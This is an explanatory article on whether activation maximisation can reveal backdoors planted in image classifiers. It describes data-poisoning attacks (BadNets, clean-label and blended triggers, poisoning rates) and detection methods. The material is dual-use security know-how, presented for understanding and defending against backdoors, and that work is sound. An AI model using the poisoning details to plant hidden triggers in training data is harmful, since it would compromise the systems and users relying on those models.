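# Input synthesis for image classifiers, and whether it reveals hidden backdoors

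## What are input synthesis and backdoors?

Input synthesis is a way of examining a trained image classifier by choosing a label and using the network's weights to construct an image that scores highly for it. Researchers also call the technique activation maximisation or feature visualisation. A backdoor, or trojan, is an association that an attacker plants in a network during training. When an image contains a particular trigger, the network outputs a class the attacker chose, and on other images it behaves normally. If the weights tie a trigger to a class, an image synthesised for that class might contain the trigger, and someone looking at it could discover the backdoor without having seen a triggered photograph.

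### From pixels to logits

An image classifier is a function whose input is a list of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in backdoor research, has 3,072 values. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function to every result. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions on the training images match their labels.

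Write $g_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on image $x$. The class margin of a class $t$ is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes:

$$m_t(x) = g_t(x) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(x)$$

The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If a road-sign classifier gives an image the logits 9 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", the margin of "stop" is 5 and that of "speed limit" is −5. A positive margin means that the network assigns the image to that class, and a large one means that every other class has a much lower logit. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) bases one of its backdoor detectors on the largest margin that an optimised image can reach.

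The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one for every pixel value. Each slope gives the rate at which the logit rises as that pixel value rises, with the others held still. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$g_t(x + \delta) \approx g_t(x) + \nabla_x g_t(x) \cdot \delta$$

so among all changes of a given small size, the one that points along the gradient raises the logit most. A computer gets all 3,072 slopes in a single backward pass through the layers. Training relies on the same calculation, except that there the slopes are those of the training error with respect to the weights. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights. Input synthesis holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels, in many small steps up the slope.

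The simplest classifier has no hidden layers, and its logit for class $t$ is a weighted sum, $g_t(x) = w_t \cdot x + b_t$. The gradient is $w_t$ for every image, and the highest-scoring image of a given Euclidean norm is $w_t$ rescaled. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the synthesized image can depend on the starting image.

### Planting a backdoor

The standard example is a road sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a collection of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training data. They did this three times, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, and so obtained three networks.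 These classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

The sticker is the trigger, the stop signs are the source class and the speed limits are the target class. Tampering with training examples in this way is called data poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of all training images that the attacker has altered or relabelled. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks, has 50,000 training images. Poisoning 0.1% of them, or about 50 images, can be enough to implant a working backdoor.

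Backdoor attacks differ in how much power the attacker needs. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer hands all of the training to a dishonest contractor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that an insider with much less power can also succeed, by adding a few images to a face-recognition data set without knowing the design of the network or the rest of the data.

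The road-sign backdoor is one-to-one, since the attacker intends it to turn a single source class into the target. An all-to-one backdoor works on images of every class. The difference is partly one of intention, because a network trained on a few stickered stop signs has not been trained to classify other stickered signs correctly. Yang and colleagues tested a small patch as a one-to-one trigger on CIFAR-10, and the network also classified 54% of triggered images from classes other than the source as the target. When they added triggered images from those other classes to the training data with their correct labels, the figure fell to about 25%.

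BadNets poisoning is called dirty-label because the altered images carry wrong labels. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this has two drawbacks for an attacker. The attacker needs access to the labelling process, and anyone who looks through the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. Adding a trigger to these images would teach the network little on its own, since the network can already classify them by their ordinary features. The method in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore first perturbs the images to make them harder to classify, which makes the trigger easier to learn by comparison. The perturbations are too small to change how a person would label the images.

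*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as needing a higher poisoning rate than dirty-label attacks while achieving a lower success rate. The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their clean-label attack reached 88.5% success at a poisoning rate of 5%, while a dirty-label patch reached 99.9% at 0.1%.

### Kinds of trigger

Stickers are only the most obvious choice. The experiments on backdoor detection use at least seven kinds of trigger:

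- A patch covers a small part of the image, as the yellow square does. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, used patches of random colours, some of them semi-transparent, and trained their networks to respond wherever in the image the patch lay.
- A blended pattern is a second picture mixed into the whole of the first. Chen and colleagues mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon into photographs of faces, by the formula $x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the cartoon and $\alpha$ its share of the mixture. A small $\alpha$ makes the cartoon hard to notice.
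- A faint additive pattern changes pixel values by an amount too small to see. One example is a chessboard spread over the whole picture with a strength of 3 on a brightness scale of 255.
- An image warp bends the picture slightly and adds nothing to it. The attack in *WaNet* (2021) uses a small, smooth distortion, of a sort that people are bad at noticing and networks are good at detecting.
- A style trigger is a manner of rendering. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), an image sets off such a backdoor after an algorithm has redrawn it in the style of another picture.
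- A natural object is something that could plausibly be in the scene, such as a bird in the sky. The attacker may not have to edit anything, only to find or take photographs that contain the object.
- A pattern that varies with the image comes from a second network, which computes a fresh trigger for each picture. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) adds the requirement that a trigger made for one image must fail on another.

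Some triggers are easier to see in a synthesised image than others. A yellow square has its own appearance and could show up on any background, whereas a warp is a change to an existing picture and can't be shown separately. A network also doesn't always learn the trigger the attacker intended. The paper that introduced the warping attack reports that its first networks had a high attack success rate but had learned pixel-level traces left by the warping software instead of the distortion itself.

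### Why ordinary testing misses it

Classifiers are usually checked by measuring their accuracy on labelled images held back from training. Those images do not contain the trigger, and on images without the trigger a backdoored network has had the same training as a clean one. Gu and colleagues showed how well a backdoor can evade this check, using a classifier of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the clean images, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident. Across all 90 combinations of source and target digit, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell, while the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered images.

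Backdoors sometimes cause larger drops in accuracy. In the road-sign experiment, the network with the bomb trigger averaged 87.1% on clean images, against 90.0% for a clean network, and 76.3% on genuine speed-limit signs, against 88.3%. But an inspector would need a clean network of the same design to notice this, and normally has only the suspect one. Accuracy also varies between networks for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks on each of two data sets. On CIFAR-10, the clean networks averaged 67.1% and the backdoored ones 65.3%, with a standard deviation of about two points among the backdoored networks, so a single network's accuracy is almost no help in telling which group it came from.

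The backdoor is visible in the network's internal activity. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign networks that became active only when the sticker was present. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest that this is because the network gives a genuine speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons. When they plotted the activity of the last hidden layer for all training images labelled "speed limit", the genuine and poisoned images formed two separate clusters. This is a good way to find poisoned images if you have the training data.

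### What the inspector has, and what would count as success

Often only the trainer has the training images. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) lists the typical cases: a firm that has outsourced its training, the users of a phone app that contains a classifier, and the owner of an old system whose training data have been lost. In these cases the inspector has the weights, and so can run any image through the network and compute any gradient. The inspector does not know what the trigger looks like, which class it leads to, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

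Someone checking a classifier for a backdoor may have a few clean images. Xiang and colleagues consider this a mild assumption. They give the example of dog breeds, where one public database may have been used for training and a second is available for testing. The detectors that Yang and colleagues propose mostly use only ten clean images per class. Basic input synthesis needs none, which is a large part of its appeal.

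In a backdoored road-sign network, both the sticker that acts as the trigger and the features the network uses to recognise real speed limit signs raise the logit for "speed limit". Gradient ascent changes the image in whichever direction raises that logit fastest at each step, and nothing in the procedure separates the planted association from the legitimate one. It is therefore unclear whether an image optimised for the target class will show the trigger or the normal features of the class.

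Whether a synthesised image reveals a backdoor depends on what the inspector wants from it. One goal is to see the trigger, which requires a person to look at the image and recognise that the yellow square does not belong there. A second goal is to name the target class. Synthesis produces an image for every class, and if one of ten classes is the target, a random guess will be correct one time in ten. A third goal is to flag the network as backdoored, where false alarms on clean networks count as much as missed backdoors. Yang and colleagues had to add a decision threshold to one published detector because the original version reported a backdoor in every clean network they tested.

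Researchers do not all define detection the same way. Yang and colleagues count a detection only when the method both flags the network and names the right class, and they do not ask whether a person could recognise the trigger. A method can easily succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. An unusually large margin may flag a network and identify its target class even if the image that reached that margin looks like static. A method may also reproduce a yellow square trigger perfectly, but a viewer could still mistake it for part of the sign.

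## How is an input synthesised for a class?

Synthesis starts from a trained network with fixed weights and a chosen class $t$. The aim is an image that gives the class a high score without looking too unlike a real picture:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\, g_t(x) - \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(x) \Big]$$

Here $g_t$ is the logit of class $t$. Each penalty $R_i$ is large for some unwanted kind of image, such as a very grainy one, and the weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much the penalty counts against the logit.

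The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces the idea to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who called it activation maximisation. They used no penalties and instead held the norm of the image, roughly its overall contrast, at a fixed value. A typical procedure now runs as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
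2. Run the image through the network and record the logit of class $t$.
3. Run a backward pass to get the slope of the objective with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each pixel value a small distance in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Clip any value that has left the range a real image can have.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the objective no longer rises or after a set number of rounds.

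With a step size $\eta$, one round is

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \eta\, \nabla_x \big[g_t(x) - \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i R_i(x)\big]\Big)$$

The details vary between papers. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. When they also restricted the pixel values of their digit images to between 0 and 1, the results got worse. To their knowledge, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman were the first to apply the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013). They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end.

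The random start matters more in some networks than in others. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starting images for each unit of small networks trained on digits and on 12-by-12 patches of photographs, and most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern. Larger classifiers are less consistent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point out that a network that recognises dogs should respond both to close-ups of faces and to whole animals in profile, but a single run usually produces one picture. They suggest optimising several images together, with a term that penalises similarity between them. This could help with a backdoored class, where the trigger and the class features are two separate ways to raise the same logit. But they also found that the penalty can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes, which an inspector could mistake for a trigger.

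### Logit, probability or margin

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit. The obvious alternative is the softmax probability $p_t$, since that is what the classifier reports. The slope of its logarithm shows why the choice makes a difference:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = (1-p_t)\,\nabla_x g_t \;-\; \sum_{k \neq t} p_k \nabla_x g_k$$

The first term raises the logit of the chosen class and the second lowers the logits of all the others. The earlier road-sign image has logits of 9 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", which give "speed limit" a probability of under 1%. If the optimisation lowers the "stop" logit from 9 to 0 and leaves the other logits unchanged, that probability rises to 94%, although the image contains no more evidence of a speed limit sign than before.

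When Simonyan and colleagues optimised the probability instead, the images were less distinct, and they gave this as the reason. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they are less sure why. It may simply be harder to optimise through the softmax function. The formula gives this some support, because both terms shrink towards zero as $p_t$ approaches one, so the gradient fades once the network is confident. Olah and colleagues add that probabilities work well when a strong model of natural images constrains the search.

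The class margin lies between the two. Its gradient is $\nabla_x g_t - \nabla_x g_{k^*}$, where $k^*$ is the other class that currently scores highest. The second term pushes down the score of only one other class at a time, and the gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. An image optimised for the margin should leave out features that the target class shares with $k^*$ and exaggerate features that distinguish the two classes. For example, if two kinds of sign both have a red border, the border adds little to the margin.

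For a backdoor, the margin has another advantage over the logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so training fixes only the differences between logits. A network can therefore learn to respond to a sticker on a stop sign partly by raising the "speed limit" logit and partly by lowering the "stop" logit. Maximising the margin takes both changes into account, while maximising the "speed limit" logit ignores the second. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024), a paper on a backdoor detector, mentions an earlier detector that relies on the target class having an unusually large margin.

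### Why an unrestricted search produces static

Without penalties or other restrictions, all three objectives tend to give an image that looks like noise but that the network labels with great confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) found such images without gradients in most of its experiments, using an evolutionary search that alters images at random and keeps the ones with the highest class probability. On a classifier of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce static that the network labelled as a digit with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 of the classes reached 99%. When the digit classifier was retrained with the fooling images as an extra class, the search found new images that fooled it.

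This happens partly because small changes to many values add up. If the slopes of the logit for the 3,072 values of a small colour image average 0.1 in size, then changing every value by 0.02 in its favourable direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the logit by about $3{,}072 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 \approx 6$. That is a large increase, yet a person would hardly notice the change to the image. A recognisable shape requires neighbouring pixels to move together, and many of them would then move against their own slopes. Gradient ascent instead moves each value in the direction that raises the logit, which tends to produce static. Training does not prevent this, because the training images contain no static from which the network could learn to reject it.

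The design of the network also contributes. Many classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. Olah and colleagues found that each layer that shrinks the image leaves a chequerboard pattern in the gradient. They report that a long optimisation brings out some of what a unit detects, but covered in fine noise.

Even for a clean network, an unrestricted search finds static that the network classifies with high confidence, so a high score is weak evidence of a backdoor. Revealing a trigger requires an image prior, which is a penalty, parameterisation or generator that limits the images the search can produce. But triggers are often unnatural, so a prior designed to remove unnatural features may remove the trigger as well.

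### Penalties on pixel values

The L2 penalty of Simonyan and colleagues favours low contrast by summing the squared pixel values, measured from the average training image: $R_{L2}(x) = \|x\|_2^2$. In a linear classifier with weights $w_t$, the best image under this penalty is $w_t / 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, so the penalty changes only the strength of the pattern. Deep networks are not linear, but the linear case is a fair guide to how little the L2 penalty reduces noise.

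Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the form that Hussein and colleagues use,

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{c} \sum_{(u,v)} |x_c(u) - x_c(v)|$$

where $c$ runs over the colour channels and $(u,v)$ over all pairs of pixels that lie side by side or one above the other. The penalty favours flat areas with few edges. Olah and colleagues credit its introduction to Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2015.

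The L2 and total variation penalties can rank two triggers in opposite orders. On a plain grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, one trigger might be a 4-by-4 patch that is 0.8 brighter than its surroundings in every channel. Another might be a chessboard pattern that brightens every second pixel by 3/255, which is too faint to see. The L2 penalty is about 31 for the patch and 0.2 for the chessboard. Total variation is about 38 for the patch and 70 for the chessboard, because every pair of neighbouring pixels in the chessboard differs.

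The procedure doesn't limit a synthesised pattern to the strength the attacker chose. The L2 penalty on a very weak pattern is almost zero, so any pattern that raises the logit will appear in the image at some strength, and it may grow until a person can see it. But doubling a pattern's strength doubles its total variation penalty and roughly doubles its effect on the logit, so if a faint chessboard raises the logit by less than the penalty, a strong one usually will too.

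A related method is to blur the image between steps. Blurring weakens fine detail more than broad shapes, and Olah and colleagues note that it removes real edges along with the noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several similar restrictions and produced clearer pictures than earlier work.

### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Another approach is to search for an image that keeps its score under small changes. At each step the program applies a random transformation $\tau$ before it computes the gradient, so the optimisation maximises the average score $\mathbb{E}_\tau[g_t(\tau(x))]$. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues pad the image, shift it by up to 16 pixels, change its size by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding. Even small transformations suppress a lot of noise,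 because noise depends on exact alignment with the network's weights.

The effect of a chessboard pattern with one-pixel squares also depends on alignment. Moving the image by one pixel swaps the light and dark squares, so if a network responds only to the original alignment, the pattern raises the class score after half of the shifts and lowers it after the other half. A convolutional network may respond to the pattern wherever it starts, in which case shifts do little harm, but rotation and scaling still distort the grid.

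Whether a patch trigger survives the shifts depends on how the attacker trained the network. Harikumar and colleagues trained theirs to respond to the patch anywhere in the image, so that trigger should survive. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues placed in the corner of a digit image might not, since most shifts move it away from the one place where it works. The shifts also have to suit the size of the images. Sixteen pixels is a small distance in a large photograph but half the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

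### Describing the image by something other than pixels

The optimisation can adjust pixels directly, or any other set of numbers from which a computer can draw an image, provided that gradients can pass through the drawing step. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) explains why the choice of numbers, called the parameterisation, changes the result even though the objective stays the same. The objective has many local peaks, and the parameterisation influences which one the ascent reaches. Some parameterisations also cannot express every image.

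A Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Fine waves are much weaker than broad ones in natural images, so Olah and colleagues scale the waves to give all frequencies equal energy relative to those images. They also separate the colours, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs. If the scaling factor is one divided by the frequency, a step of plain gradient ascent changes each wave in proportion to the square of that factor. On a 32-by-32 image, a one-pixel chessboard then grows about 500 times more slowly than a wave that crosses the picture once.

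This parameterisation rules out no image, so the chessboard could still appear given enough steps. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it to different peaks, partly because their images were still improving when they stopped. An inspector also stops before the search is finished, so the picture favours broad shapes. A small patch has sharp edges that need many fine waves, so it is likely to look like a soft blob.

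A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is more restrictive. It is a small network that maps a pixel's coordinates to its colour, $(x, y) \mapsto (r, g, b)$, and the optimisation adjusts the network's weights. Neighbouring pixels have similar coordinates, so they tend to get similar colours. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail, but *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez, 2019) describes CPPN images as overly smooth and adds wave components to recover the missing detail.

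Smooth images can still be unrecognisable. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune switched their ImageNet search from separate pixels to CPPNs, the median confidence rose from 21.59% to 88.11% in a quarter as many generations. People still could not name the objects, although someone who knew the class could often see a connection, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Many of the images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. A backdoor trigger might also appear in a synthesised image as several scattered copies.

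Experiments on backdoored networks confirm that the parameterisation matters, but its smoothness alone does not predict the effect. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* compared several ways of showing people a trigger. Images of the target class drawn with a CPPN were among the most helpful, and those drawn with a Fourier parameterisation were among the least. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in 224 by 224 images, so a smooth drawing could still convey their shape and colour. The results are therefore weak evidence about a trigger of three or four pixels.

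Mordvintsev and colleagues also describe a parameterisation with transparency, which looks promising for finding patches. Each pixel gets an opacity as well as a colour, the program places the image over a new random background at every step, and the objective rewards transparency. Areas that do not matter to the score should fade away, so a small patch that is enough to activate the target class could remain opaque.

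### Image generators

The strongest priors come from networks that have learned what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Researchers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal activity of a classifier. The optimisation changes only the code $y$:

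$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\, g_t(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,\big], \qquad x^* = G(\hat{y})$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The results looked far more realistic than earlier synthesised images. However, the search can return only images that the generator can produce. A generator trained on photographs can probably produce a bird in the sky, but it may have no code for a square of random colours, and it is even less likely to have one for a faint chessboard.

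Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that synthesised images can show what a classifier relies on. When a photograph of a lawn mower on grass scores highly, the grass may or may not have contributed. But if an image synthesised for the lawn mower class includes grass, the classifier has probably learned to use it. Similarly, a sticker on a synthesised speed limit sign would be evidence of a backdoor. However, a generator that has seen many lawn mowers on lawns could add the grass regardless of the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues offer evidence that the overall structure of their images does not come from the generator, but Olah and colleagues warn that with learned priors it may be unclear which parts came from the classifier.

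Image quality fell as the classifier's design became less like that of the network used to train the generator, so a poor image may reflect a mismatch between the two networks. The researchers chose their settings by picking the images that looked best, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. This is risky for inspection, because an inspector might discard an otherwise good picture that has a strange coloured square in it. Robust feature-level adversaries, a family of methods for synthesising patches, also adjust the internal values of a generator.

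### Smoothed and robust classifiers

It is also possible to leave the image unrestricted and change the function being climbed. A smoothed classifier averages the score over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar{g}_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,g_t(x+\varepsilon)\,]$$

Its gradient is the average of the gradients at those noisy copies. Averaging tends to cancel slopes that depend on the exact pixel values, while slopes that persist across the copies remain. A high-contrast patch should survive the averaging because it stands out from moderate noise. A faint pattern is more likely to be lost, because noise can disrupt the features the network uses to detect it.

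To make a classifier adversarially robust, its trainer repeatedly perturbs the training images, within a small limit, in whatever way most misleads the network. The gradients of such networks tend to follow the visible parts of objects. A common limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, so this training also pushes a network to ignore a pattern of strength 3. Someone inspecting a suspect network can't assume it was trained this way, and retraining it could weaken the backdoor before anyone sees it. Smoothing requires no retraining, which is why SmoothInv, a method that searches for triggers, uses smoothed gradients.

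If a trigger raises the target class's score, the priors should affect the trigger roughly as follows. Most of these entries are deduced from how the priors work rather than measured.

| Prior | Small high-contrast patch | Faint, fine pattern over the whole image | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Gets through at lower contrast | Gets through, perhaps amplified | Gets through |
| Total variation | Gets through if its effect is strong | Mostly lost | Gets through with little texture |
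| Random transformations | Gets through unless tied to one position | Mostly lost | Gets through |
| Fourier parameterisation | Blurred | Very slow to appear | Gets through |
| CPPN | Blurred or lost | Lost | Gets through in simplified form |
| Image generator | Lost unless the generator can draw it | Lost | Gets through if the generator can draw it |
| Smoothed gradients | Gets through | Weakened | Gets through |

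Synthesis is more likely to recover a faint pattern made of broad shapes than a chessboard. The Hello Kitty cartoon that Chen and colleagues blended into photographs has large flat areas, so total variation, waves and CPPNs could all allow it. L2 is the least restrictive of these priors, but it also allows the noise that makes a trigger hard to see. It makes sense for an inspector who doesn't know the type of trigger to run the synthesis several times with different priors.

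### Vision transformers and diffusion priors

Most of this work used convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and passes information between them through its layers. The algorithm needs only a gradient, so it works on transformers unchanged. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one framework to both kinds of network, at intermediate layers as well as the output, and also uses it to generate adversarial examples. Hussein and colleagues synthesised images from transformers trained on ImageNet, using only L2 and total variation penalties. Cutting the image into squares also shrinks it in large steps, so one would expect grid-shaped noise here too, and synthesis still needs a prior.

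Researchers have moved towards using diffusion models as priors. These models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) performs gradient ascent on such a model's compressed internal representation, then decodes the result into an image. It examines the diffusion model itself. The optimisation starts from an image that already contains the feature of interest, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

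Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model to study features inside DINOv3, a vision model. They criticise ordinary activation maximisation for returning an extreme image that is unlike typical natural ones. They also criticise methods that steer a diffusion model with text prompts, because a prompt can convey only part of what a feature responds to. (A warp or a chessboard would be especially hard to put into words.) Their own method draws samples from the distribution

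$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $s$ is the score under study and $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts. Of all distributions with the same average score, this one stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

We can use the formula to calculate when such a prior would hide a trigger. Let $s$ be the logit of the target class, and suppose that one natural image in a billion contains something that works as the trigger and raises $s$ by 15. With $\beta = 1$, the trigger multiplies the weight of those images by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, but there is still only about one triggered image for every 300 others, even before counting the genuine members of the class, which also have high logits. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is $e^{30}$, and triggered images outnumber the others by about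 10,000 to one. But if the diffusion model gives the trigger a probability of zero, as it might for an artificial patch unlike anything in its training data, no value of $\beta$ will make the trigger appear.

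## Which should appear in the image, the class's own features or the trigger?

Within the limits set by the image prior, the content of a synthesised image depends on how much the trigger raises the class score compared with the class's ordinary features. For a linear classifier, where this is easy to calculate, the highest-scoring image usually contains both, in proportions that depend on the weights and on whether the search limits the image's norm or its range of pixel values. Deep networks follow the linear case only roughly.

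### How a trigger enters the weights

Yang and colleagues use the linear case to motivate their detectors. The logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot x$, with a constant 1 added at the end of $x$ so that the weights include the constant term. They assume that training builds the weight vector of a clean class by adding up that class's own training images, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. For the target class $t$, the sum also includes an image $b$ that contains the trigger:

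$$w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i\, x_i^{(t)} + \alpha b, \qquad \gamma_i \ge 0,\ \alpha > 0$$

The triggered image began as a member of another class, so in general no combination of clean target images reproduces it exactly. The part of $\alpha b$ that such a combination can reproduce counts as class features. The remainder, $b_\perp$, is perpendicular to all the clean target images. Writing $c$ for the total of the class features, we get $w_t = c + b_\perp$. As for any linear classifier, the best input with a norm of 1 is the weight vector rescaled:

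$$x^* = \frac{c + b_\perp}{\|w_t\|}, \qquad g_t(x^*) = \|w_t\| = \sqrt{\|c\|^2 + \|b_\perp\|^2}$$

The synthesised image therefore mixes class features and trigger in the same proportions as the weights do.

The derivation leaves out that training usually also subtracts images of other classes from a weight vector. This matters for a backdoor because it can subtract the trigger from the weights of the source class. The split also fails if weighted sums of the target class's clean images can produce any picture. This could easily happen on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class and only 3,072 pixel values per image, and $b_\perp$ would then be zero. It is safer to treat the split as approximate, with the class features in directions where the class's clean images have large components and the trigger mostly in directions where those components are small.

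Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) plotted the weights of a real poisoned classifier of this kind in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a wide gap, to tell handwritten 7s from 1s. The trigger was a random 3-by-3 patch in the bottom right corner, and they poisoned 10% of the training data. The trained classifier had large weights in that corner, so a synthesised image would have shown a mark where the patch goes. This was an easy case because the corner of a digit image is almost always dark, so the class features hardly interfere with the trigger there.

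*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) covers the extreme case, in which clean images do not use the trigger's direction at all. It proves that the best linear classifier is then the sum of one part fitted to the clean data and another fitted to the poisoned sample. On clean images, this classifier behaves exactly like one trained without the poison. No test on clean images could reveal such a backdoor, but synthesis would show the trigger because it is still in the weights.

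### A worked example

Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ is the direction of the class features and $v$ is the direction of the trigger. Suppose the target class has the weight vector $4u + 3v$, which has length 5. Among images of norm 1, $0.8u + 0.6v$ has the highest logit, which is 5. Suppose also that a clean class has unusually distinctive features, and that its weight vector has length 5 with no trigger component. Its highest logit is also 5, so we can't tell from the scores which class the attacker chose.

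To address this, Yang and colleagues forbid the directions that the clean images use. The target class can then still reach a logit of 3 through the trigger, while the clean class falls to 0. The table also gives the result for a weaker trigger.

| Class | Class part | Trigger part | Class features in image | Trigger in image | Best logit | Best logit without class features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
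| Target, strong trigger | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Target, weak trigger | 4 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 4.03 | 0.50 |
| Clean, distinctive features | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The weak trigger makes up about 0.12 of the image. The best logit is only 0.03 higher than it would be without a backdoor, so an inspector who looked only at the logits would have no reason to suspect this class.

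A small share of the norm can still be easy to see if it is concentrated in a few pixels. A 3-by-3 patch covers 27 of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image. If the class features spread evenly over the whole image, the strong trigger gives each patch value a contrast of $0.6/\sqrt{27} \approx 0.115$, against $0.8/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.014$ elsewhere, or eight times as much. The weak trigger has about 1.3 times the contrast of its surroundings, which a viewer could easily miss. A trigger that covers the whole image doesn't gain contrast in this way.

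The two directions need not be perpendicular. If the trigger is at 60 degrees to the class features, the same lengths of 4 and 3 combine to 6.1, and forbidding the class direction leaves 2.6 instead of 3. An attacker can also deliberately build the trigger from class features. Yang and colleagues did this with "dog" as the target class, blending random 8-by-8 crops of a dog's face into images of other classes. An image synthesised for "dog" would contain parts of a dog's face with or without that backdoor, so an inspector couldn't use them to determine whether the backdoor was present.

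### Limits on pixel values instead of the norm

Many searches do not fix the norm of the image, and only keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier, each value should then go to whichever extreme raises the logit:

$$x_i^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_{t,i} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } w_{t,i} < 0 \end{cases}$$

Only the sign of each weight matters. If the trigger's weights outweigh those of the class features inside the patch, the patch appears at full contrast however strong the backdoor is. A yellow square would have red and green at 1 and blue at 0. But the other 3,045 values also go to 0 or 1, even those with tiny weights, so the rest of the picture has the same contrast as the patch.

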